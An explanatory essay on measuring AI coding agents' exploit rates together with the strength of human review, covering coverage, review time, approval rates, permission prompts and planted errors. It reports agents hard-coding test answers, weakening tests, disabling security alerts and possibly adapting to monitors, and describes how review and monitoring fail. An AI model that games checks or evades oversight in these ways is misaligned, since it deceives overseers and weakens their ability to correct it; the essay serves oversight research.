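# Tracking AI exploit rates and human oversight together as early warning signs

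## Why exploit rates and human checking have to be read together

AI systems that write software or carry out research sometimes pass the checks on their work without having done the work. Developers can count how often this happens and measure how closely people check what the systems produce. Both figures could serve as early warning signs, because more cheating or weaker checking should show up some time before a serious failure does. But people can count only the cheating they find, so a falling count may mean either that the systems have improved or that people are checking less closely. Tracking both figures over the same period and the same work is a way to tell which has happened.

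### An example and its vocabulary

Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent (a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands with little supervision) to write a function that calculates the late fee on an overdue invoice. The project's test file lists five sample invoices with their correct fees. The agent opens the file and writes code that returns the listed fees for those five invoices and a rough guess for any other. All five tests pass. The agent submits the change as a pull request (a request for other programmers to approve it), with a short note saying that late fees are implemented and the tests pass. The reviewer, who has thirty more requests waiting, reads the note, sees that the tests passed, scrolls through the code and approves it. The day's records show one change tested, one change reviewed and no problems found.

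Researchers have discussed cheating by coding agents and weak human review in separate papers. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of coding agents, lists a cheating behaviour in which the agent finds the expected answers in the test file and writes code that simply returns them. *The End of Code Review* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that human review of agent code turns into a rubber stamp because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. No documented case of both problems occurring together has come to light, which is unsurprising because an exploit that the reviewer also missed would mostly leave no record.

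An exploit is an action by which an AI system satisfies a check or reward without doing what the check is meant to ensure. Most of the literature calls this "reward hacking", which *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) defines in much the same way, giving hard-coded answers and altered tests as examples. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other methods used in software tasks, such as looking up a project's own fix online or changing the machinery that decides which tests run. These actions are not always exploits. A change to the test machinery can be an honest compatibility fix, and the escalation-channel study allows an agent to read the test files. Someone therefore has to confirm each suspected exploit, and the count depends on the standard they apply.

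The true exploit rate is the share of all AI work items that contain an exploit, whether or not anyone notices. Developers cannot observe it directly. They can observe the detected exploit frequency, which is the number of exploits found and confirmed divided by the number of items audited. The late-fee change counts as an exploit in the true rate, but it slightly lowers the detected frequency because it counts as an audited item with no exploit found.

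Oversight intensity is the amount of checking that takes place. Its three parts are coverage (the share of AI work items that are reviewed), audit depth (how much of an item the reviewer examines, such as only the changed lines or also the tests, the logs and a fresh run), and active review time. The late-fee review counts in full towards coverage but adds very little depth or time. A separate measure, the catch rate, is the share of faults in reviewed items that reviewers notice. A developer can estimate it by planting known faults, called seeded errors, in the review queue. Coverage multiplied by catch rate gives the detection probability, the chance that checking finds a given exploit.

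The detected exploit frequency can fall while more exploits escape, as an invented example shows. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a month, of which 50 contain an exploit. Reviewers check 800 changes, chosen at random, and catch 60% of the exploits in them, so they find 24 and 26 escape into use. The detected frequency is 24 out of 800, or 3%. Six months later, 80 of the 1,000 changes contain an exploit, but reviewers check only 500 and catch 30% of the exploits in them, so they find 12 and 68 escape. The detected frequency has dropped by a fifth, to 2.4%, while the number of escaped exploits has more than doubled. A developer would need to know the catch rate to estimate the true frequency from the detected one, and could otherwise mistake the drop for progress.

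Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count failures that have already happened, from leading indicators, which they expect to change before a failure. A count of customers charged the wrong late fee is a lagging indicator. Coverage, audit depth and catch rate are meant to be leading indicators. Detected exploit frequency falls between the two, since it counts past exploits, which are usually small, and is an early sign of larger failures only if small exploits and large failures share causes.

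### Migration towards an unseen boundary

The idea that safeguards can weaken gradually and out of sight comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of work on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He argued that disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl happened because whole organisations had drifted towards an accident under pressure to cut costs, not because independent failures happened to coincide.

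Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three edges. The firm fails economically past the first edge, staff have more work than they can accept past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third. People keep trying small variations within the area, which he compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Management pushes these variations away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push work towards the third edge. Safety campaigns counter them only while somebody keeps the campaigns going.

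Rasmussen argued that people do not see this edge approaching because engineers protect dangerous systems with several defences. An operator who skips a check sees no immediate effect, because another defence holds. Whether skipping it was safe depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which the operator usually cannot see. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, docking and timetable had each made sense locally to the people who made them. By the end, an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour was enough to trigger the accident, and if that one hadn't, another would have.

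Rasmussen thought adding a safety margin was a poor remedy, because people adapt and use the margin up. He preferred to make the boundary visible to those working near it, and wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He also explained that when accidents are small and frequent, such as injuries that keep people off work, counting them is enough to measure safety directly. Where a single accident would be intolerable, as in nuclear power, operators have to verify during operation that each defence still works. Exploits in agent-written code may well be frequent enough to count, but failures in which a developer loses control of its own AI systems are not, so tracking that risk means monitoring the state of the defences.

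Rasmussen's model fits a code reviewer with little adjustment. Requests pile up, managers want them cleared, and a quick skim almost never causes a visible problem. Applying the model to an AI system takes more care, because Rasmussen wrote about people and firms, and an AI system has no workload to escape. But training can create a similar pressure toward shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards outputs that pass a check. If a shortcut passes as reliably as honest work and is easier to find, training can reinforce it, even if the system has no intention to deceive.

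A skimmed review does little harm if the model rarely cheats, and careful reviewers catch most of the shortcuts a model takes. Either the exploit rate or the checking can therefore get worse for a time without visible effect. In coupled migration, exploits become more common while checking weakens, and each change reinforces the other. Reviewers who find fewer exploits plausibly come to trust the system and check less. Weak review leads to more exploits only if approvals influence the model in some way, for instance because the developer trains on approved work. Without that link, the two trends may still coincide, but they do not drive each other.

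The evidence that such migration follows from the pressures Rasmussen named is partly theoretical. A system dynamics simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift he described under a variety of scenarios. This supports the logic of his account, but a simulation cannot show how common the drift is in real organisations.

### Four ways a lab's controls can weaken

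The closest application to AI development is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs a generic frontier AI lab from public materials, with a coding agent working inside it, and examines it with three hazard-analysis methods from systems safety. One of these, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, divides an operation into linked functions and is used to examine what can happen when several of them vary at once, each within acceptable limits. It produced four patterns, none of which involves a component failing.

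In correlated control drift, the safeguards loosen together. One set of policies governs the developers' coding standards, the agent's permissions, the review rules and the alert thresholds of the monitoring software. Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to the permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. They keep the same review rules as the number of pull requests grows, and they don't update the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to productivity pressure, alert fatigue and growing trust. They therefore all reduce the safety margin, and eventually a problem that gets past one control gets past the rest. Removing monitoring rules especially affects exploit counts, because any exploits those rules would have caught later go uncounted, and their absence looks like good behaviour.

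A new model behaves differently from its first day in use, while the monitors are still calibrated for the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Changing models can also make exploits harder to see. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement, in its own documentation for GPT-6 Astra, of a decrease in monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If detected exploits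 fall in the week of an upgrade, a lower catch rate is therefore one of the first explanations to consider.

Codebase saturation is slower. The agent writes code, people merge it, and the agent then reads the merged code as context for its next task. Over months, the tests, the documentation and the reviewers' sense of what looks normal come to reflect the agent's judgement, including any systematic blind spot it has. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) compared pull requests within the same repositories and found that those made with agents add new tests more often, while human ones more often modify or delete existing tests. Agent-supported work therefore tends to add to the tests used to check later work. The comparison does not establish that the added tests share the agent's blind spots, which is what would make saturation dangerous.

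Carlucci and colleagues call their last pattern rationale-anchored review. The reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its change before or alongside the code, and then reviews the code to confirm the stated intention. Time pressure is not the cause, since careful reviewers with plenty of time are anchored too. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites repository research in which the descriptions that agents write are associated with how reviewers engage and whether they merge the change. This may be because good descriptions accompany good code. But if the anchoring is real, the catch rate can fall while hours of review hold steady, and a developer who tracks only oversight intensity will miss the decline.

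Carlucci and colleagues state two limits of their analysis. First, the method calls for observing how people actually work, but the analysis relies on public documents, which describe how labs intend to work. Only developers have the records over time that could show whether the drift is happening or how strong the anchoring is, and without them the paper does not rank its patterns by likelihood or severity. Second, the method assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions and that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

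Exploits cast some doubt on that second assumption. An agent can special-case a test without planning to evade anyone, but training may have favoured whatever gets past the check, so the effect on the reviewer is much the same as if it had planned to. If an agent adapts its behaviour to its monitors, the four patterns would probably understate the risk, because its exploits would be concentrated where checking is weakest.

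### Reading the two series side by side

The table sets out the four combinations. "Checking" has to cover both oversight intensity and catch rate, for the reason that anchoring makes plain.

| | Checking up | Checking down |
|---|---|---|
| Detected exploits up | Unclear. Reviewers may be finding exploits they used to miss, or models may be exploiting more. | Bad sign. Weaker checking is turning up more exploits, so the true rate has probably risen and more exploits escape. |
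| Detected exploits down | Good sign. Models are probably exploiting less, unless their exploits have become harder to recognise. | Unclear, and the most dangerous case to misread. Models may have earned lighter checking, or weak checking may be hiding a rising true rate. |

A rise in detected exploits is bad news in the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column it may result from better checking. Reducing checks may be sensible if models really have improved, but the detected count cannot establish that they have, because less checking also lowers the count. The invented figures given earlier fall in the bottom right-hand cell, but so would a lab whose models had become more honest and whose managers had rightly moved reviewers to other work.

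Even the two clearer cells can be misread. Reviewers who check fewer items often keep the ones that look risky, which raises the detected exploit rate even if the models have not changed. A stricter definition of an exploit does the same. Krasnovsky (2026) ran into related problems in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* when trying to measure Rasmussen's drift in running software. The measure was the share of requests that were repeat attempts. In two test runs this share was 16.67%, with a permitted limit of 50%, but it had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other. Lowering the limit to 20% then put the system much closer to a violation, although its behaviour had not changed. A single exploit or review figure is therefore of little use without its history and a record of when the rules changed. Krasnovsky's method also does not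 measure organisational pressures, and neither would a pair of exploit and review figures.

*The End of Code Review* argues that human review of agent code gives no genuine assurance. If so, there seems little point in tracking how much review takes place, which is half of the scheme. But that is a claim about the catch rate, and seeded errors can test it. Replacing the reviewers with other AI agents, as the paper favours, would not remove the problem either, because the exploit count would then depend on those agents' coverage and catch rate.

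### What developers publish

The parts needed to track exploit rates and human checking together already exist separately. Safety science describes the migration toward unsafe practice, software repositories record reviews, monitoring systems flag suspected exploits, and developers can plant faults to test whether reviewers notice them. There is no known published trial of the whole combination at an AI developer, and no developer is known to publish both exploit rates and measures of human checking over time.

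OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that the company tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across the steps of a training run and monitors its internal use of models. The company also publishes individual cases, including one in which an agent disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to monitoring notifications. The document acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that such measurements depend on the work the models receive and the failures the monitors can detect, and that changes in users and tasks make models harder to compare.

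Figures on checking have so far appeared one at a time. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI's automated monitoring covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with review some 30 minutes later, and that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week. The two figures measure different things, a monitoring model's coverage and the amount people read, and neither comes with a catch rate or an earlier value for comparison. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to disclose such operational figures periodically.

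Some of the unpublished data may not even be collected. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, the UK government's AI Security Institute warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the properties oversight depends on are not routinely tracked. Many ordinary software teams may not keep records of what their coding agents do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with these agents, only 41 of 203 reported logging or auditing what the agents did, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' code.

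## Measuring how much human checking takes place

Teams usually have a log of what their reviewers do, even if they don't keep one for their coding agents. A code-hosting platform such as GitHub records who opened each pull request, who reviewed it, what they wrote and when they approved it. Some companies' review tools also record how long a reviewer had a change on screen, and agent products record which actions a user allowed. Researchers have used these records to measure checking in several ways. Each measure can change for reasons unrelated to how carefully anyone looked, so its exact definition matters.

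### Coverage

Coverage is calculated from the platform's record of review events, and it depends on who counts as a reviewer and which items go into the denominator. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question staff about AI-written work, and supports the proposal with review data from 2,135 public repositories run by 224 organisations that develop AI. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks of its opening. Reviews by bots don't count, and pull requests that authors merged without any review stay in the denominator. The eight-week limit keeps months comparable, because older pull requests have had longer to collect reviews.

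The clearest fall in coverage comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share with at least one human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review had risen from about 19% to about 84%. A coverage figure that counted both kinds of review could have held steady despite the fall in human review. Bots produced about 38% of the review records, so filtering them out makes a large difference.

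Revert rates, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one, stayed flat throughout. Although He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, they acknowledge that reverts miss many defects. Reverts are an even poorer guide to exploits, because people revert a change only after they notice something wrong with it. The late-fee function that returns memorised answers would stay in place until a customer complained. If fewer people read the code, fewer would notice such problems, so a flat revert rate, like a low exploit count, could mean either that exploits are rare or that people are missing them.

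A fall in coverage can also be deliberate. Late in the study, the firm began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. *RADAR* describes Meta's system for approving low-risk changes without human review, which has handled more than 535,000 changes with a revert rate one thirteenth of the normal rate. The low rate is unsurprising because the system selects for safe changes. Exempting trivial changes is a different decision from exempting changes to a payment system, but a single company-wide coverage figure cannot distinguish the two.

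In the repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people reviewed around 80% of merged pull requests with no trace of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted repositories by number of contributors instead of number of pull requests, which suggests that a few busy repositories were responsible for it.

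The study also separated out 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which suggests automation. Their share of merged requests grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged requests at the start and 19.8% in June 2026. Some of that drop reflects a changing sample, since the June figure was 43.6% in the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied. The study defined the group by volume alone and did not establish that AI agents wrote the code, so the figures describe very high-output accounts, some of which may run fleets of agents.

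Coverage also depends on whether the reviewer is independent. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025 by who handled them. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer both reviewed the agent's code and fixed it. That developer may well be the person who prompted the agent. A rule that only excludes reviews by the request's author would count this as an independent review if the agent opened the request from its own account, but as no review if the developer opened it under their own name. A team that switched from developer accounts to agent accounts would therefore see its coverage jump without any change in who reads the code.

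### Items per reviewer

The same review events can be used to calculate how many AI work items each person reviews in a given period. This load helps explain the fall in coverage at the firm He and colleagues studied. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so a count of items probably understates the extra reading. The count can overstate it too, because a team that splits its work into smaller requests raises the count without adding code.

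Review work is rarely spread evenly. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tried to spread it at Meta by having the review tool suggest less busy colleagues. In an experiment with 28,000 developers, people accepted these suggestions when the colleague had reasonable expertise, and otherwise looked down the list for someone more experienced. Reviews therefore tend to pile up on those who know the code best, and an average across all staff can look manageable while those few are overloaded. In a study by He and colleagues, a small number of very active reviewers caused spikes in the monthly average but not in the median, so they reported medians.

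### Audit depth and comments

A developer can measure audit depth by grading each review on a fixed scale, from reading only the changed lines, to also reading the tests, then the logs, and finally doing a fresh run. Ordinary review events do not show how far a reviewer got, but a developer could infer it from the files the reviewer opened, the log pages they visited and the test runs they started. A reviewer who runs the change on their own machine may leave no trace. The depth needed also varies with the work, since a corrected spelling mistake does not need a fresh run.

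Researchers working with existing records have mostly used written comments as a proxy for human checking. He et al. distinguish substantive reviews, which contain at least one human comment, from silent approvals, which contain none. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. A silent approval does not prove that the review was shallow, because a reviewer can read every line, rerun the tests and find nothing worth mentioning.

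A finer measure is the number of comments per thousand changed lines. For merged pull requests that a person reviewed, Bodkin and colleagues count the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines, excluding overall summaries, and divide by the number of lines added or deleted. They cap the count at 20 comments per reviewer per request, so that one long argument does not dominate the measure, and cap the size of a request at 20,000 lines. Changed lines include those in generated files and copied libraries.

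Reviewers made 3.96 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026, they made 1.82 on pull requests without traceable AI use and 1.44 on those with it. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the first group includes some AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

Their monthly totals show that most of the decline in comments per thousand lines came from larger changes. In early 2024, a reviewed pull request averaged about 366 changed lines and 1.45 comments. In June 2026, a request without traceable AI use averaged about 603 lines and 1.1 comments. Comments per request thus fell by about a quarter, while comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. The decline is still a concern if each added line can hide a fault, but much less so if the additional lines are in generated files that nobody would have read in 2024 either.

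The number of comments can also fall because reviewers have changed what they comment on. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that it had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said that AI reviewers now deal with the small problems. One comment about a flawed design may be worth more than ten about variable names, but it still counts as one. The same study describes fatigue and skipped reviews, so both explanations can be true within one company.

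Comments can also rise without any increase in independent checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) cites research in which people commenting on agents' pull requests were often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently. An instruction to try another approach looks the same in the log as a fault that a reviewer found. The paper's survey of 239 practitioners also found that reviewers decide how much effort to spend partly by whether the request has a clear scope, evidence of testing and a responsible owner. Presenting requests better could therefore attract more review even if the quality of the code stays the same.

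This may be why He and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments after the company set its target, but went through no more rounds of revision. The extra comments might reflect closer scrutiny, or they might be questions about code that its author could not readily explain.

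### Active review time and queue time

Active review time is how long a reviewer spends looking at a change, and queue time is how long the change waits for someone to look at it. Public platform records show when a pull request was opened and when a reviewer submitted a review. The interval between those times includes both queue time and active review time.

Companies measure code review time in different ways. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) measures time-to-merge, from publishing a change for review to merging it, and quotes Meta's definition of "Time In Review" as the time a change spends waiting on review across all its review cycles. Meta (2022) tried to shorten that wait because engineers whose slowest quarter of changes took longer were less satisfied. Pressure for speed could encourage rubber-stamping, so the company also tracked "Eyeball Time" as a safeguard.

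Meta's review tool logs how long an engineer looks at the page. Rigby and colleagues point out that other projects could do the same, because SmartBear, a commercial review tool, has used viewing times since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked too briefly for the size of the change. Their own experiment at Meta shows why viewing time and waiting time need to be measured separately. When an author sent a change to a whole team, the tool named one person to review it. Time In Review, which measures how long a change waits, fell by 11.6%, and the experiment found no sign that reviewers rushed. The wait got shorter because someone had clear responsibility for the review.

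Confusing the time a pull request waits with the time a person spends reviewing it matters most in the best-known study of how people review agents' code over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined public GitHub projects during seven months of 2025. It covered the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, 11,429 reviews in total, and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when a review was submitted rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half.

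That figure more than tripled, but it includes the time a request waits for review, so it doesn't measure how thorough reviewers are. If an agent opened a request at 9:00 a.m. and the reviewer first looked at it at 10:30 p.m., then approved it 40 seconds later, the log would record about thirteen and a half hours. Between the first and last tenths of reviews, ordered by the reviewer's experience, comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words written fell by 28%. Yu and colleagues think requests waited longer and reviewers spent less time inspecting them. They had no viewing times, however, so they inferred the shorter inspections from the comments. They allow that the delay could also come from a growing backlog, from reviewers leaving routine agent requests until last, or from a change in when people submit requests.

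Dividing the interval into phases helps only partly. He and colleagues split it into "pickup", which runs from the opening of a request to the first human review, and "review lead", which runs from that review to the merge or closure. They exclude bots from the first phase because a bot that replies within seconds would make pickup time almost zero. AI-authored requests spent about 20% longer in review lead than comparable ones, but this phase also includes waiting, such as when the author revises the code or the reviewer works on something else.

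Total times can also mislead in the other direction. At the same company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit to completion at the worst point in 2025. That figure later fell because more requests bypassed substantive human review. For requests that did receive such a review, the equivalent figure was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

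Viewing time can also mislead. A reviewer may leave the page open over lunch, which mostly inflates long views and can be limited by stopping the clock when the reviewer is inactive. A reviewer may also read the code in their own editor, where the review tool records nothing, so a careful review can look like rubber-stamping. Even so, if a growing number of 600-line changes were approved after 20 seconds and the team had not changed its tools, the trend would be hard to explain except by less careful review.

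### Approval rate

Yu and colleagues define the approval rate as the share of submitted reviews whose outcome is "approved". The other possible outcomes are a request for changes and a comment without a verdict. This rate differs from the share of pull requests that receive an approval, since one pull request can have several reviews. If reviewers stop leaving a round of comments before they approve, the rate rises even though they accept the same pull requests.

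The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments without a verdict made up most of the remainder throughout. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's reviews gives a smaller increase, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This estimate is safer because the last tenth of the pooled reviews may come disproportionately from the heaviest reviewers, who could have been more lenient from the start. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

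Smaller requests do not explain the rise in approval, because the median size of agent requests barely changed. Nor had reviewers become more lenient towards everyone, since their approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over the same months. Among those who reviewed several agents, approval of Codex, Copilot and Devin rose by about nine percentage points each, although these groups were small. Approval also followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but the two are difficult to separate because they rise together for any one person.

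Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that agents' code deserves more trust. They may have deliberated for longer under a heavy workload and then tended to approve. Or they may have become habituated, approving by reflex after many requests that caused no trouble. The second has little support because longer delays barely correlated with approval. Yu and colleagues favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, with a correlation of −0.556. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the code would have kept inspecting it as closely.

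That argument is weaker than the correlation suggests, because the number of comments partly reflects how many problems a reviewer finds. If agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would approve more and comment less. All four agents in the main comparison received updates during 2025, and the paper states that it had no direct measure of code quality over time. Without such a measure, approval rates in this or any other study cannot distinguish justified trust from habituation.

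### Permission prompts and standing rules

Approval rates also exist for an earlier stage, when the agent is still working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The same users evidently can refuse requests, and they do so much more often when a request describes a whole course of action.

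The comparison is an imperfect test of attention. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they think it is dangerous. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. But it also tested users by planting dangerous commands among the prompts, and most of those tested approved them.

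The two figures show why different kinds of approval should be counted separately. If a session contains 50 permission prompts and one plan, users approve about 96% of all requests. If they began approving every plan without review, the combined rate would rise only to 97%, even though reviewing plans may be the most useful check.

Approval rates also leave out every action that needs no prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and a further 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which can themselves run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks entirely. Each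 rule replaces many later decisions with one early decision. If people exempt the safest commands first, the remaining prompts should be riskier and the approval rate should fall. An approval rate that stays at 97% while rules spread could therefore mean that users have become less careful.

A product change can make approval rates from before and after it impossible to compare. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans started in "auto mode", in which a classifier allows or blocks each action and the user sees few prompts. Approval rates from July and September would therefore describe different sets of requests.

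### Approving less and interrupting more

Weaker oversight is hard to define because experienced users of Claude Code approve individual actions less often but interrupt the agent more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

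Other explanations account for part of the pattern. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's account as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that the default settings required approval of every action, so some users may have changed them to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up earlier. Experienced users may set longer tasks, which give them more opportunities to interrupt within each turn even if they pay no more attention.

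The choice of denominator considerably affects the result. Suppose each turn contains ten actions. Over 100 turns, a new user who answers a prompt for every action makes 1,000 decisions. If that user rejects 3% of the prompts and interrupts five turns, they step in 35 times. An experienced user who approves no actions individually and interrupts nine turns steps in nine times. The experienced user has nearly twice as many interruptions per turn as the new user, but about three quarters fewer interventions per action.

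Users may intervene less often but more effectively if they have stopped reading harmless prompts and watch for real trouble instead. The reasons people gave for interrupting offer mixed evidence for this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions mostly keep the work on course, which is a different kind of oversight from approval and, for some purposes, a weaker one. Watching works when a problem develops slowly enough to notice and the user can undo the damage, but not when a single command deletes a database.

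Users can miss an exploit whether they approve each action or watch the session. In the late-fee example, the agent reads a test file, edits some code and runs the tests. A user approving each action would see three ordinary requests, and a user watching the session would see steady progress and a pass. Neither would be likely to spot the shortcut without reading the agent's code. A developer should therefore record permissions and interruptions separately from reviews of finished work, and not let an increase in one make up for a decrease in the other.

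It also matters which tasks people oversee. The Decoder reports that on Anthropic's public interface for developers, some form of human oversight accompanied 87% of the agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks are not always riskier, but an average across all tasks would hide this difference.

### A minimum set of measures

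A developer can avoid most of these confusions by dividing work into risk tiers before measuring anything. The highest tier might contain tests and grading code, permissions, monitoring software and anything that affects how the company trains its models. An ordinary tier would hold product code, and a low tier would hold documentation and routine updates. The developer should assign each change to a tier before anyone reviews it, using a written rule based, for instance, on which files the change touches. The developer should also publish the number of items in each tier and every revision to the rule. Otherwise, staff under pressure could raise coverage in the highest tier by classifying fewer changes as high-risk.

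| Measure | What to report for each tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of items reviewed by a person who neither prompted the agent nor edited its change, and separately the share reviewed by AI; range across repositories and accounts | AI review can fill the gap as people withdraw, and a high average can hide busy accounts that almost nobody reviews. |
| Audit depth | Share of reviewed items at each step: changed lines, tests, logs, fresh run | Hard-coded answers are easiest to recognise with the code and tests side by side. |
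| Active review time | Median and lowest tenth, within bands of change size | Rubber-stamped items gather at the low end, where a few long reviews would hide them in an average. |
| Queue time | Median and slowest tenth, from opening to first human review | A growing backlog is an early sign of overload, and a separate clock keeps waiting from looking like careful reading. |
| Load | Items and changed lines per reviewer, with the median and the share handled by the busiest tenth | A few experts may carry most of the work, and larger changes add reading that a count of items misses. |
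| Actions without prior approval | Share of agent actions that run under standing rules or with permission checks off; range across users | These actions never reach an approval rate, however broad the rules become. |

The set excludes approval rate and comments per thousand lines because both vary with code quality. They remain useful to outside researchers, who usually have only public records, and to teams whose tools do not log viewing time. Such teams can track silent approvals of large, high-risk changes as a rough substitute, as long as they treat an increase as a reason to recheck some of those changes, not as proof that reviewers have stopped reading.

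## Measuring what reviewers catch with planted errors

A reviewer can spend ten minutes on the late-fee change, open the test file, read the logs and still approve it, leaving customers with the wrong fees. The review would look careful by its coverage, depth and time figures, because those measure effort. Only the catch rate, estimated from seeded errors, shows how well reviewers find mistakes.

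Measures of how hard people search can stay almost the same even when people find more. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 32 students to look for a T or an O among Ls and Qs on a screen while an eye tracker followed their gaze. In one of two blocks, the researchers added screens with a planted target and pointed it out afterwards. The students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets in that block and 68.0% in the other. On screens with no target, however, they looked at about 16.5 of the 24 letters in one block and 16.8 in the other, and took roughly seven seconds in both.

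People can also look at a fault without noticing it. In the block without planted targets, the students missed 32% of targets. They never looked at the target in 17.8% of cases, so in about 14% they looked at it but did not report it. A code reviewer can likewise scroll past five memorised fees with the lines in full view.

Making people search harder has helped less than one might expect. Becker and colleagues list several earlier attempts, including an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the screen they had skipped and a forced delay before they could answer, but neither of these eliminated the misses. The comparison with code review is loose, because code review depends more on reasoning than on spotting shapes. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that a rule such as "keep every change open for five minutes" would do more than increase the recorded review time.

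### How to plant errors in a review queue

The developer bases the planted errors on exploits that people have confirmed in its own agents' work, such as functions that return memorised answers, weakened tests, or edits to the scripts that decide which tests run. Ordinary bugs would measure a different skill, because a reviewer who is good at spotting off-by-one errors may never think to compare a function with its test file. The mix of planted errors should follow the mix of real exploits, with a separate catch rate for each type. These rates do not cover types of exploit that nobody has discovered yet.

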